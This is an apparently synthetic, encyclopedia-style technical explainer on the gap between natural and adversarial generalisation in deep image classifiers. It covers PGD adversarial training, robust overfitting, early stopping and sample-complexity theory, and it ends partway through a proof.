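# The gap between natural and adversarial generalisation in deep learning, and regularisation as a way to close it

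## What are natural and adversarial generalisation, and which gaps are compared?

Generalisation is the extent to which a trained model does as well on new data as on its training data. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. Adversarial generalisation is the extent to which a model that withstands such alterations on its training images also withstands them on new images. Deep neural networks pass an input through many layers of simple functions, whose numerical weights a training algorithm adjusts. Their accuracy often falls much more between training and test on altered images than on unaltered ones.

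Most of the measurements come from two small image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits. Error under attack can be low on training data but high on test data, which *Does Order Matter* (2026), a paper on the theory of robustness, still calls a persistent challenge.

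### Adversarial examples and the attacker's allowed set

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named images "adversarial examples" if a network misclassifies them after a change that a person hardly notices. They took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the change r of smallest Euclidean length that would make the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they solved it approximately with a standard optimiser, and they fooled every network they studied on every image they tried. Random noise does far less damage. Networks still classified 51% of MNIST digits correctly under noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy fell to 0% after tailored changes of standard deviation about 0.06. Many of the altered images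 also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the weakness does not depend only on the particular training sample.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear model. Thousands of changes too small to notice can add up to a large one if they all push the output the same way. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum over n inputs and an attacker may move each input by at most ε. The attacker does the most damage by moving every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This shifts the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so with ε at 8/255 of the pixel range, the usual limit on that dataset, the shift is about 96 times the average weight. A random change of the same size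 mostly cancels itself out, and if the weights are all equally large, it typically shifts the sum by less than twice the size of one weight.

Goodfellow and his co-authors used the same reasoning to derive an attack that needs little computation, the fast gradient sign method. The network's loss is a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. The method computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction. A step of 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, gave to a photograph. With a far larger step of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

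Robustness is defined relative to what an attacker may do, usually specified as a set of allowed images around each original x. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, no single pixel value may change by more than ε, and in the ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. The altered image must also stay within the legal pixel range. At the common CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, an ℓ∞ attacker who changes every value by the maximum produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, while an ℓ2 attacker can change one value by the full 0.5. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the set and radius are reported with it. Both balls only approximate the set of images that look the same to a person, and neither includes, for example, a small rotation.

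### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method takes one step, and one step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones and returns to the allowed set after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool, with the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

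Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss, S for the set of allowed changes and α for the step size. The projection Π moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors started from a random point and took seven steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

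Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The expectation is taken over the distribution D from which images and labels come. This distribution is unknown, so training uses an average over the training images instead, which is why generalisation becomes a question. Each training step first uses PGD to search for a damaging change to each image in a small batch, with the weights held fixed. It then keeps the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights with an ordinary gradient step to lower the loss on them. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the gradient at the worst-case point, though its conditions do not strictly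 hold for these networks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial training loss still fell steadily. With seven PGD steps, each update takes roughly eight times the gradient computation of an ordinary one.

A failed attack does not prove that no successful one exists, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, now the standard test, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one using the usual cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack searches at random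 using only the network's outputs, with no gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry et al., it gave 44.04%, compared with the reported 47.04%.

Regularisation is any constraint, penalty or procedure that favours solutions expected to do better on new data. For example, weight decay adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. A penalty can close the gap between training and test error while making test error worse. Szegedy and colleagues report that a linear classifier trained on MNIST with weak weight decay had 6.7% training error and 7.4% test error. With a penalty ten thousand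 times heavier, it had 21.2% training error and 20% test error. The classifier also became harder to fool, as the average distortion needed to make it misclassify every training image rose from 0.062 to 0.14. Adversarial training can also act as a regulariser. Goodfellow and colleagues used it, with the fast gradient sign method, to reduce the natural test error of an MNIST network that already used dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%.

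### Natural and adversarial risk

"Risk" is the statistician's word for expected loss. With the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is just the share of mistakes. Write f for the classifier and B(x) for the allowed set around x, including x itself. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the two kinds of error as

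$$R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) = P\left[f(x) \neq y\right], \qquad R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = P\left[\text{some } x' \in B(x) \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\right]$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong, and adversarial error is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a mistake. In papers, "standard" and "clean" also mean natural, and "robust" means adversarial. Each accuracy is 100% minus the matching error.

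Both probabilities refer to the population, meaning all the images that the distribution could produce. Each has a sample counterpart, which is the same share computed over the n training images and is marked with a hat in the formulas below. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) defines natural and adversarial risk in this way for a general loss, each on the population and on the sample. Training can directly lower only the sample versions, but users of the model care about the population ones, which can be estimated on a test set not used in training. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an error rate near 50% has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, which is small compared with the gaps discussed here.

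### Four differences that papers call a gap

The natural generalisation gap is the natural error on the population minus the natural error on the training sample. This is the standard generalisation gap in machine-learning textbooks, and test error minus training error is an estimate of it.

The adversarial generalisation gap is the difference between a model's adversarial error rates on the training images and on the test images, with the same kind of attack used on both sets. Many papers call this the robust generalisation gap.

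The natural-robust difference is a model's natural test accuracy minus its robust test accuracy, measured on the same images without and with the attack. It does not involve training data. Confusingly, it is also often called a gap. Schmidt and colleagues describe a large gap between "standard" and robust accuracy on harder datasets, and a page later they describe a generalisation gap between training and test.

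The natural accuracy cost compares two models, one trained adversarially and one trained normally, on the same unaltered test images. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) calls this quantity the "cross generalization gap" and defines it as the test loss of the robust model minus that of the standard model, averaged over possible training sets of a given size. This definition involves no training error and no attack at test time, so the paper's title can mislead a reader who has the adversarial generalisation gap in mind. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the natural accuracy of normally trained networks with that of the robust models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The robust models include 98 for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The size of the difference depends on which normally trained network serves as the reference.

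A method can improve one of these quantities while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse. For example, if a network's adversarial test error falls because its natural test error has fallen, the natural-robust difference may stay the same.

### Boundary error, and what separates the adversarial gap from the natural one

A model can fail on an image under attack in two ways. Either it gets the image wrong to begin with, in which case the attacker need do nothing, or it gets the image right and some allowed change spoils the answer. No image falls into both groups. Counting the images in each gives an identity that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the basis of a training method:

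$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

The last term is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly when unchanged but incorrectly after some allowed change. The name refers to the boundary between two classes. Each of these inputs lies on the correct side of it, but close enough that an allowed change can move the input across.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin on an image is the size of the score w·x + b, taken as positive if the image is classified correctly and negative if not. The worst ℓ∞ change of radius ε lowers the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The boundary error is therefore the share of images whose margin is positive but no greater than that amount.

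The identity holds for any collection of images, since it only sorts them into groups. It holds for the population and, separately, for the training sample. Subtracting the sample version from the population version gives

$$\underbrace{R_{\mathrm{adv}} - \hat{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}}_{\text{adversarial gap}} = \underbrace{R_{\mathrm{nat}} - \hat{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}}_{\text{natural gap}} + \underbrace{R_{\mathrm{bdy}} - \hat{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}}_{\text{gap of the boundary error}}$$

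So the adversarial gap exceeds the natural gap by exactly the generalisation gap of the boundary error. This difference is the excess gap. It is positive when training has moved the class boundaries beyond the reach of adversarial perturbations for the training images, but not for new images that the network classifies correctly.

The natural-robust difference on test data is the test boundary error, because both equal adversarial error minus natural error on the same images. The excess gap is that difference minus the corresponding difference on the training images. When a network is almost perfectly robust in training, the training difference is near zero, so the excess gap nearly equals the test difference, which may be why papers use the two interchangeably. But they can differ by as much as 100 points. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the inputs lie on a line and the correct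 label alternates in stripes of width ε. The classifier with the lowest possible natural error labels every input correctly, but every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the classifier's adversarial error is 100% on both training and test data. The natural-robust difference is therefore 100 points, while all the generalisation gaps, including the excess gap, are zero.

The derivation depends on measuring error by counting mistakes. Researchers often plot the cross-entropy loss instead. One can still subtract the natural gap from the adversarial one, but the difference is no longer a share of images. It also reflects how confident the network is, including on images it gets wrong with or without an attack. Real attacks find only some of the damaging changes, so measured boundary errors are lower limits for both training and test images.

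### The early CIFAR-10 model, and MNIST

The example that first drew attention to the gap dates from 2017 and 2018. Yin and colleagues report that a residual network (a common design for image classification) trained on CIFAR-10 by the method of Mądry and colleagues reaches about 96% robust accuracy on the training images but only 47% on the test images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network the same way and also found 47% robust test accuracy, about 50 points below the training figure. They report a "standard test error" of about 87% on natural test images but evidently mean accuracy, since Mądry and colleagues report 87.3% natural accuracy for their network.

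None of the three papers states the natural training accuracy next to these figures, so we assume it was 100%. The table treats the figures as if they came from one network. The last row uses the natural accuracies that Mądry and his co-authors published for the same wide network under adversarial and under ordinary training.

| Quantity | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial generalisation gap | 96 − 47, robust accuracy, training minus test | 49 |
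| Natural generalisation gap | 100 − 87, natural accuracy, training minus test | 13 |
| Excess gap | 49 − 13 | 36 |
| Natural-robust difference | 87 − 47, both on test images | 40 |
| Natural accuracy cost | 95.2 − 87.3, two models on test images | 7.9 |

The boundary error gives the same excess. It is 100 − 96 = 4% on the training images and 87 − 47 = 40% on the test images, a difference of 36 points. This result depends little on the assumption that natural training accuracy is 100%. An image that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change is also classified correctly when unaltered, so natural training accuracy cannot be lower than the robust figure of 96%. If it were exactly 96%, the natural gap would be 9 points and the excess 40. The excess is therefore between 36 and 40 points, and roughly three quarters or more of the adversarial gap comes from images that the network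 classifies correctly until they are attacked.

These figures are for a fully trained network. The gap changes greatly during training, and adversarial test error can even rise late in training while adversarial training error keeps falling, which is known as robust overfitting. The 2018 numbers still show clearly how the gaps are calculated, but they are out of date as a measure of how robust a CIFAR-10 model can be. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has grown with larger networks and large amounts of good synthetic training images.

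The same training produced only a small adversarial generalisation gap on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues found robust test accuracy of around 90%, and test error under attack stayed close to training error under attack throughout. This was despite a much larger allowed change than on CIFAR-10. Mądry and his co-authors let each pixel value move by 0.3 of its range, against about 0.03 for the photographs. Their network had 98.8% natural accuracy and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, and Croce and Hein later lowered the robust figure only to 88.5%. The natural-robust difference is thus about ten points, and because the adversarial generalisation gap is small, most of the mistakes under attack must already occur on the training images. Natural accuracy was only slightly below the 99.2% that the same network reached under ordinary training. Schmidt and his co-authors suspect that MNIST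 is unusually easy, because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white and a network can undo a moderate change by rounding. If they are right, results on MNIST are weak evidence about photographs, and a method that shows a small gap on MNIST still needs to be tested on photographs.

### Why a smaller gap can belong to a worse model

Adversarial test error is adversarial training error plus the adversarial generalisation gap. A method can shrink the gap by lowering the test error, which is the goal, or by raising the training error.

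A model can have smaller generalisation gaps than another and still be less accurate on both natural and adversarial test images. In an invented example, model A has 90% robust accuracy on its training images and 55% on test images, while model B has 50% and 48%. A's natural accuracy is 99% on training images and 88% on test images, while B's is 80% and 78%. B is less accurate on both kinds of test image, yet its robust gap is 2 points against A's 35, and its natural gap is 2 points against A's 11. Its excess gap, which is the robust gap minus the natural gap, is zero against A's 24 points.

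The extreme case is a classifier that labels every picture a cat. On test data with ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time, no attack can change its answer, and all its gaps are zero. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with too few units against PGD, the networks learned to predict the same class for every image, although networks of the same size could learn to classify unaltered images well.

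Some recent work still treats a small gap as a merit in itself. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), which proposes a training method called HICAT, lists the gap in its results tables and marks lower values as better. It reports the smallest gap among the methods it compares, 1.72% on one standard network. The same tables list natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, which are a better first check of whether the method made the network more robust. The gap is more useful for diagnosing why robust accuracy is low on new images. If it is also low on the training images, a larger network or better optimisation may help. If it is high on the training images, as with the early CIFAR-10 model, the network has fitted its training set and needs something that improves generalisation, such as regularisation or more data.

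## How does the adversarial gap open up during training?

The early CIFAR-10 figure of 47% robust test accuracy comes from the end of a long training run. The same network can be considerably more robust earlier in such a run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, usually starts high and drops at fixed epochs (an epoch is one of many passes through the whole training set). Robust overfitting, the late rise in adversarial test error, tends to begin soon after the first drop. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect and measured it on four datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

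### The learning curves on CIFAR-10

Rice and co-authors repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide residual network and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Their attack was PGD with ten steps of size 2/255.

Adversarial test error fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, then climbed to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs. Accuracy therefore dropped from 56.8% to 48.6%, which is close to the 47% reported in the earlier papers. Those results probably came from networks trained well past their best point.

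After the best checkpoint, the adversarial generalisation gap widened by more than 8.2 points, because training error fell while test error rose.

Natural test error improved slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. The boundary error on test images was therefore 43.2 − 13.9 = 29.3% at the best checkpoint and 51.4 − 13.4 = 38.0% at the end. This rise of 8.7 points accounts for the whole loss of robustness. The network still recognised the unaltered images, but an attack could now change its prediction on more of them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares best and final checkpoints and describes the same pattern, in which the overfitted network still classifies the affected test images correctly when they are unaltered, but with a smaller margin.

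The effect also appears under stronger attacks. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a wide residual network for 400 epochs with TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on the split between natural and boundary error. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.57% at the best epoch, the 86th, to 44.89% at the last. For a similar run, they report a final difference of nearly 60 points between robust training and test accuracy. This cannot be right, because robust test accuracy was still 46.47% under PGD, which limits the difference to 53.5 points.

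Robust overfitting still occurs in recent work. Yan, Huang and colleagues (*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, 2026) trained an 18-layer residual network with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for adversarial training. Its robust accuracy fell from 45.81% at the best checkpoint to 41.73% at the last.

### Other datasets

Rice and colleagues found that adversarial test error rose on every dataset they tried. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs. In the table, "best" is the lowest adversarial test error at any checkpoint, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs. The last column compares natural test error at the same two points.

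| Dataset | Attack | Best adversarial test error (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) | Change in natural test error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | −1.4 |
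| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | +13.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, radius unclear | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | +23.1 |

Rice and colleagues report the same final errors in the conference version as in the preprint, and the same rise from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet. Both versions give the ℓ2 radius on ImageNet as 76/255 in the results table but 128/255 in the text, and the preprint's appendix gives it as 3.

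The ImageNet rows are the weakest evidence, although they look the most dramatic. Rice et al. did not train these networks from scratch but took two robust networks that another group had released and continued training them at a low learning rate. The ℓ∞ network started at 66.4% adversarial error, dipped to 62.7% at one checkpoint and later deteriorated. The curves were noisy, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs. Natural error rose from 37.0% to 50.5%, which accounts for more than half of the 22.8-point increase in adversarial error. The rest is a 9.3-point rise in boundary error, about as much as on CIFAR-10. These networks were getting worse at the task in general, so the larger increase in adversarial error does not mean that robust overfitting is nearly three times as strong on ImageNet.

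### Why longer training rarely hurts a normally trained network

People who train networks on unaltered images generally train for as long as they can. The test loss often keeps falling even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Many practitioners save the best checkpoint anyway, but it usually comes from near the end of training.

Part of the difference comes from what each error rate measures. If late training moves the class boundary closer to many test images without crossing them, natural error stays the same, while adversarial error rises with each image whose distance to the boundary falls below the attack radius. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this description. A normally trained network may undergo similar changes, but it has almost no robustness to lose, since an attacker can fool it on nearly every image from the start. The difference in measurement does not explain why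 the boundary moves closer to new images, which depends on what the network learns late in training.

### Learning-rate schedules and network width

On CIFAR-10, robust test error starts to rise just after the learning rate drops, so the suddenness of the drop could be the cause. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on an 18-layer residual network: small steps over 500 epochs, a linear decrease between epochs 100 and 150, a cosine curve, and a cyclic schedule that rose to a peak and came back down. The error curves became smoother, but robust overfitting still occurred, and each schedule's lowest error was higher than with the sudden drop.

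Tuning the size of the sudden drop in learning rate helped a little, but the adversarial test error still rose afterwards. Lowering the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 reduced the best error from 46.7% to 46.0%, while lowering it only to 0.05 gave 49.3%.

Overfitting can also begin without a sudden drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where the starting rate was only 0.01, adversarial test error began to rise before the first drop. Rice and colleagues suspect that the rate was already low enough for overfitting to begin. Wang and colleagues used a smooth schedule, and when they doubled training from 400 to 800 epochs, the best epoch moved only from the 86th to the 88th.

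A short training schedule can avoid the rise in adversarial test error by ending before it starts. In training with the fast gradient sign method, a 50-epoch cyclic schedule ended at 53.2% adversarial test error, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). Performance was worse with too few epochs and overfitting returned with too many, so this approach still requires choosing when to stop.

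Network size is another possible explanation. As a normally trained network gets larger, its test error often falls, rises around the size at which it can just fit the training set, and then falls again. Researchers use this double-descent curve to explain why very large networks do so well on new data. Longer training also lets a network fit its training set more closely, so one might expect test error to fall a second time as training continues.

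Rice and colleagues tested whether double descent could explain robust overfitting by training wide residual networks of many widths. They found double descent over width. Above a width factor of 5, final adversarial test error kept falling as the networks grew, although these networks were still far from fitting the training set under attack. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. But at every width the final network was worse than the best checkpoint, and at factor 20 the difference was still 7 percentage points. Since widening the network lowers test error but training past the best checkpoint raises it, double descent over width cannot explain robust overfitting.

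### The effect of the perturbation radius

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, compared CIFAR-10 networks trained at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust overfitting became more severe as the radius grew. They saw no notable overfitting in normal training, which is equivalent to a radius of zero, so the effect seems to grow gradually with the level of robustness required in training.

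Above 8/255 the trend appears to reverse. Between the best and the last checkpoint, robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points at 8/255 (from 47.8% to 42.5%), 4.6 points at 12/255 (from 38.7% to 34.1%) and 3.2 points at 16/255 (from 31.3% to 28.1%). Wei and colleagues argue that a network trained at a very large radius learns fewer of the useful features that it could later lose. But each network lost between 10% and 12% of its best robust accuracy, so the loss in points may be smaller mainly because there was less accuracy to lose.

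The ℓ2 results of Rice and colleagues are harder to interpret. On SVHN, the ℓ2 attack produced a much smaller rise than the ℓ∞ attack (1.2 points against 6.6), which makes sense if the ℓ2 ball is less demanding for the network. On CIFAR-100, the two rises were nearly equal. The CIFAR-10 rows don't isolate the effect of the attack, because only the ℓ∞ network was wide.

Single-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly collapses to almost zero. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this collapse to the restricted directions of one-step perturbations. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images reveals it. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a decline on test images under the same attack used in training, and it is not visible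 on the training images.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the point at which it was most robust. With a held-out set, early stopping works as follows:

1. Before training, set aside some of the training images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.
2. After each epoch, attack these images with PGD and record the adversarial error.
3. Whenever the error is the lowest so far, save a copy of the weights.
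4. Stop when the error has clearly turned upwards, or let the run finish, and use the saved copy.
5. Measure this copy once on the test set.

For the 18-layer network, this procedure gave 46.9% adversarial test error. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test error gave 46.7%, but the test set should be kept for the final measurement. The 0.2-point difference suggests that earlier papers that chose checkpoints this way gained little from it. With 1,000 images, an error rate near 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank neighbouring checkpoints but small enough to detect a rise of 5 or 8 points.

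Choosing a robust checkpoint requires measuring error on held-out images that have been adversarially attacked. In the CIFAR-10 run, natural error was lower at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint, so choosing by natural error could easily have led to an overfitted network.

Early stopping is a form of regularisation, since it limits how closely the network can fit its training set. Rice and colleagues found that none of the weight penalties they tested, used alone, did better than early stopping.

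### Early-stopped PGD training against TRADES

Early stopping also meant that researchers had to reinterpret earlier comparisons between training methods. TRADES adds a loss term that penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its altered version. Zhang and colleagues reported 43.4% adversarial test error for it on CIFAR-10, which many researchers regarded as a substantial advance over PGD training.

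Rice and colleagues found that the TRADES result relied on an early checkpoint. The TRADES paper describes a run of 100 epochs with the first learning-rate drop at epoch 75, but the public code stops after epoch 76. When they ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the first drop was the best of the run. With the longer schedule used by Mądry and colleagues, TRADES had a robust error of 44.1% at its best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end.

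They then gave ordinary PGD training the same advantage. With the same architecture and 20-step attack as in the TRADES paper, the best checkpoint had 42.3% adversarial test error, slightly below the 43.4% for TRADES. Their own PGD attack was slightly stronger and raised the errors to 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES. PGD training also had lower natural test error, at 13.9% against 15.9% for TRADES.

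This comparison shows that most of the reported advantage of TRADES came from when training stopped, though a difference of one or two points between single networks does not prove that PGD training is better. Rice and colleagues claimed more broadly that early stopping could match virtually all the recent algorithmic gains over PGD training. A method meant to reduce robust overfitting therefore has to beat an early-stopped baseline, because the final checkpoint of a long run is much easier to beat.

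### What early stopping leaves unsolved

Early stopping avoids the late rise in test error, but most of the error under attack remains. At the best CIFAR-10 checkpoint, the network classified 86.1% of the unaltered test images correctly, but PGD could make it misclassify about a third of those, giving a boundary error of 29.3% of all test images.

Stopping early can also lower natural accuracy. In the 2026 experiment of Yan and colleagues, natural accuracy was 78.60% at the best checkpoint and 82.37% at the end of training, so stopping early gained about 4 points of robust accuracy but lost about 4 points of natural accuracy. But in the 400-epoch run of Wang and colleagues, natural accuracy fell by 2.2 points after the best epoch, so stopping early improved both natural and robust accuracy.

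A different optimiser may ease the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. Yan and colleagues also tested Muon, which adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. With Muon, robust accuracy fell only from 43.86% to 43.68% while natural accuracy rose from 78.04% to 85.74%. Under a stronger version of PGD with 100 steps, robust accuracy fell more, from 47.03% to 45.12%. Robust accuracy also declined late in several other Muon runs, and Yan and colleagues still recommend using accuracy on attacked held-out images to decide when to stop training.

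Early stopping also leaves much of the available training time unused. In Wang and colleagues' run, training beyond epoch 86 of 400 only made the network worse. When they added 20 million generated images, the late decline disappeared and robust accuracy kept improving up to 2,400 epochs, so how long training keeps helping seems to depend on the data as well as the method.

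## Why would adversarial generalisation need more data than natural generalisation?

The sample complexity of a learning task is the number of training examples needed to reach a given test error. Fifty thousand photographs may be enough for a network to learn to recognise cats and ships, but too few for it to learn to recognise them robustly. This would explain why a network can withstand attacks on nearly all its training images but only about half of new ones. Schmidt and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2018 and proved that robust learning has a higher sample complexity on a simple artificial dataset.

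### The two-Gaussian model

Each example in this dataset has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x of d numbers. The input equals yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ, which the learner does not know, has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The two classes therefore form round clouds centred on θ and −θ. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow with d, up to a small constant times d^(1/4). A single coordinate is then almost useless for telling the classes apart, but thousands together are enough.

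A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. One training example is enough for this learner to reach a natural error of at most 1%, with high probability.

Robustness to an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can require many more examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the same learner reaches 1% adversarial error with 64ε²√d examples, provided that σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller radii, one example still suffices. They also prove a lower bound for every learning algorithm. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and there are fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected adversarial error is practically one half, no better than always giving the same answer. At a fixed radius, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples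 as natural learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Why noise in the weights helps the attacker

The reason is easiest to see in the exact error formulas for a linear classifier. As before, an ℓ∞ attack can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, called their ℓ1 norm. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the two errors are

$$R_{\mathrm{nat}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\theta}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad R_{\mathrm{adv}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\theta - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

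After n examples, each weight equals the true mean plus an estimation error with standard deviation σ/√n. These errors are as often positive as negative, so they largely cancel in w·θ, which stays close to d. They do not cancel in the ℓ1 norm, which ignores signs, so an attacker can use every wrongly estimated weight, whether it is too high or too low.

When estimation error dominates, the ℓ1 norm is about 0.8dσ/√n. The attacker can remove the average margin of d if n is below roughly 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² may be as large as a constant times √d, this threshold can grow like ε²√d, the same rate as in the theorem.

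### A worked example

With d = 10,000, a mean vector of ones, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, the average margin on new inputs is about 10,000 for any number of training examples. The table shows how far the attacker can lower it, how much the margin varies across new inputs, and the errors for a typical training set.

| Training examples | Attacker's reduction, ε‖w‖₁ | Spread, σ‖w‖₂ | Natural test error | Adversarial test error |
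|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,170 | 2,550 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 7,330 | 1,840 | near 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 5,380 | 1,350 | near 0 | 0.03% |
| 25 | 2,920 | 710 | near 0 | near 0 |

With one training example, the average margin is almost four times its spread, so natural mistakes are rare. An attacker reduces the margin by slightly more than its average, so more than half of new inputs fail under attack. This share varies by several percentage points depending on which training example is drawn.

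The adversarial training error is zero in every row. With one example, w is that example times its label, so the example's margin is its squared length, about 260,000. An attack that removes 10,170 cannot change the answer. The adversarial generalisation gap is therefore about 53 points, while the natural gap is 0.004 points. Nearly all of the failure is boundary error on new inputs.

More data closes the gap here because a robust solution exists. With the exact θ, a learner would keep a margin of 7,500 after the attack, fifteen times the spread of 500.

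The example also shows how loose the general bounds are at this size. The theorem behind the upper bound guarantees 1% adversarial error only from 58 examples, but four are enough. The lower bound covers only n below 0.02, so it rules out nothing, and a learner that does something cleverer than averaging might do better with one example. If σ stays at half of d^(1/4) and ε at 0.25, the lower bound doesn't rule out learning from a single example until about 90 million dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem establishes how the amount of data needed grows in high dimensions, but it doesn't tell us how many photographs a network needs.

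### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

The proof of the lower bound treats θ as random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. Given the training examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is their average, shrunk towards zero. As far as the learner can tell, new positive inputs come from a distribution centred on this estimate, and new negative inputs come from a distribution of the same shape centred on its negative.

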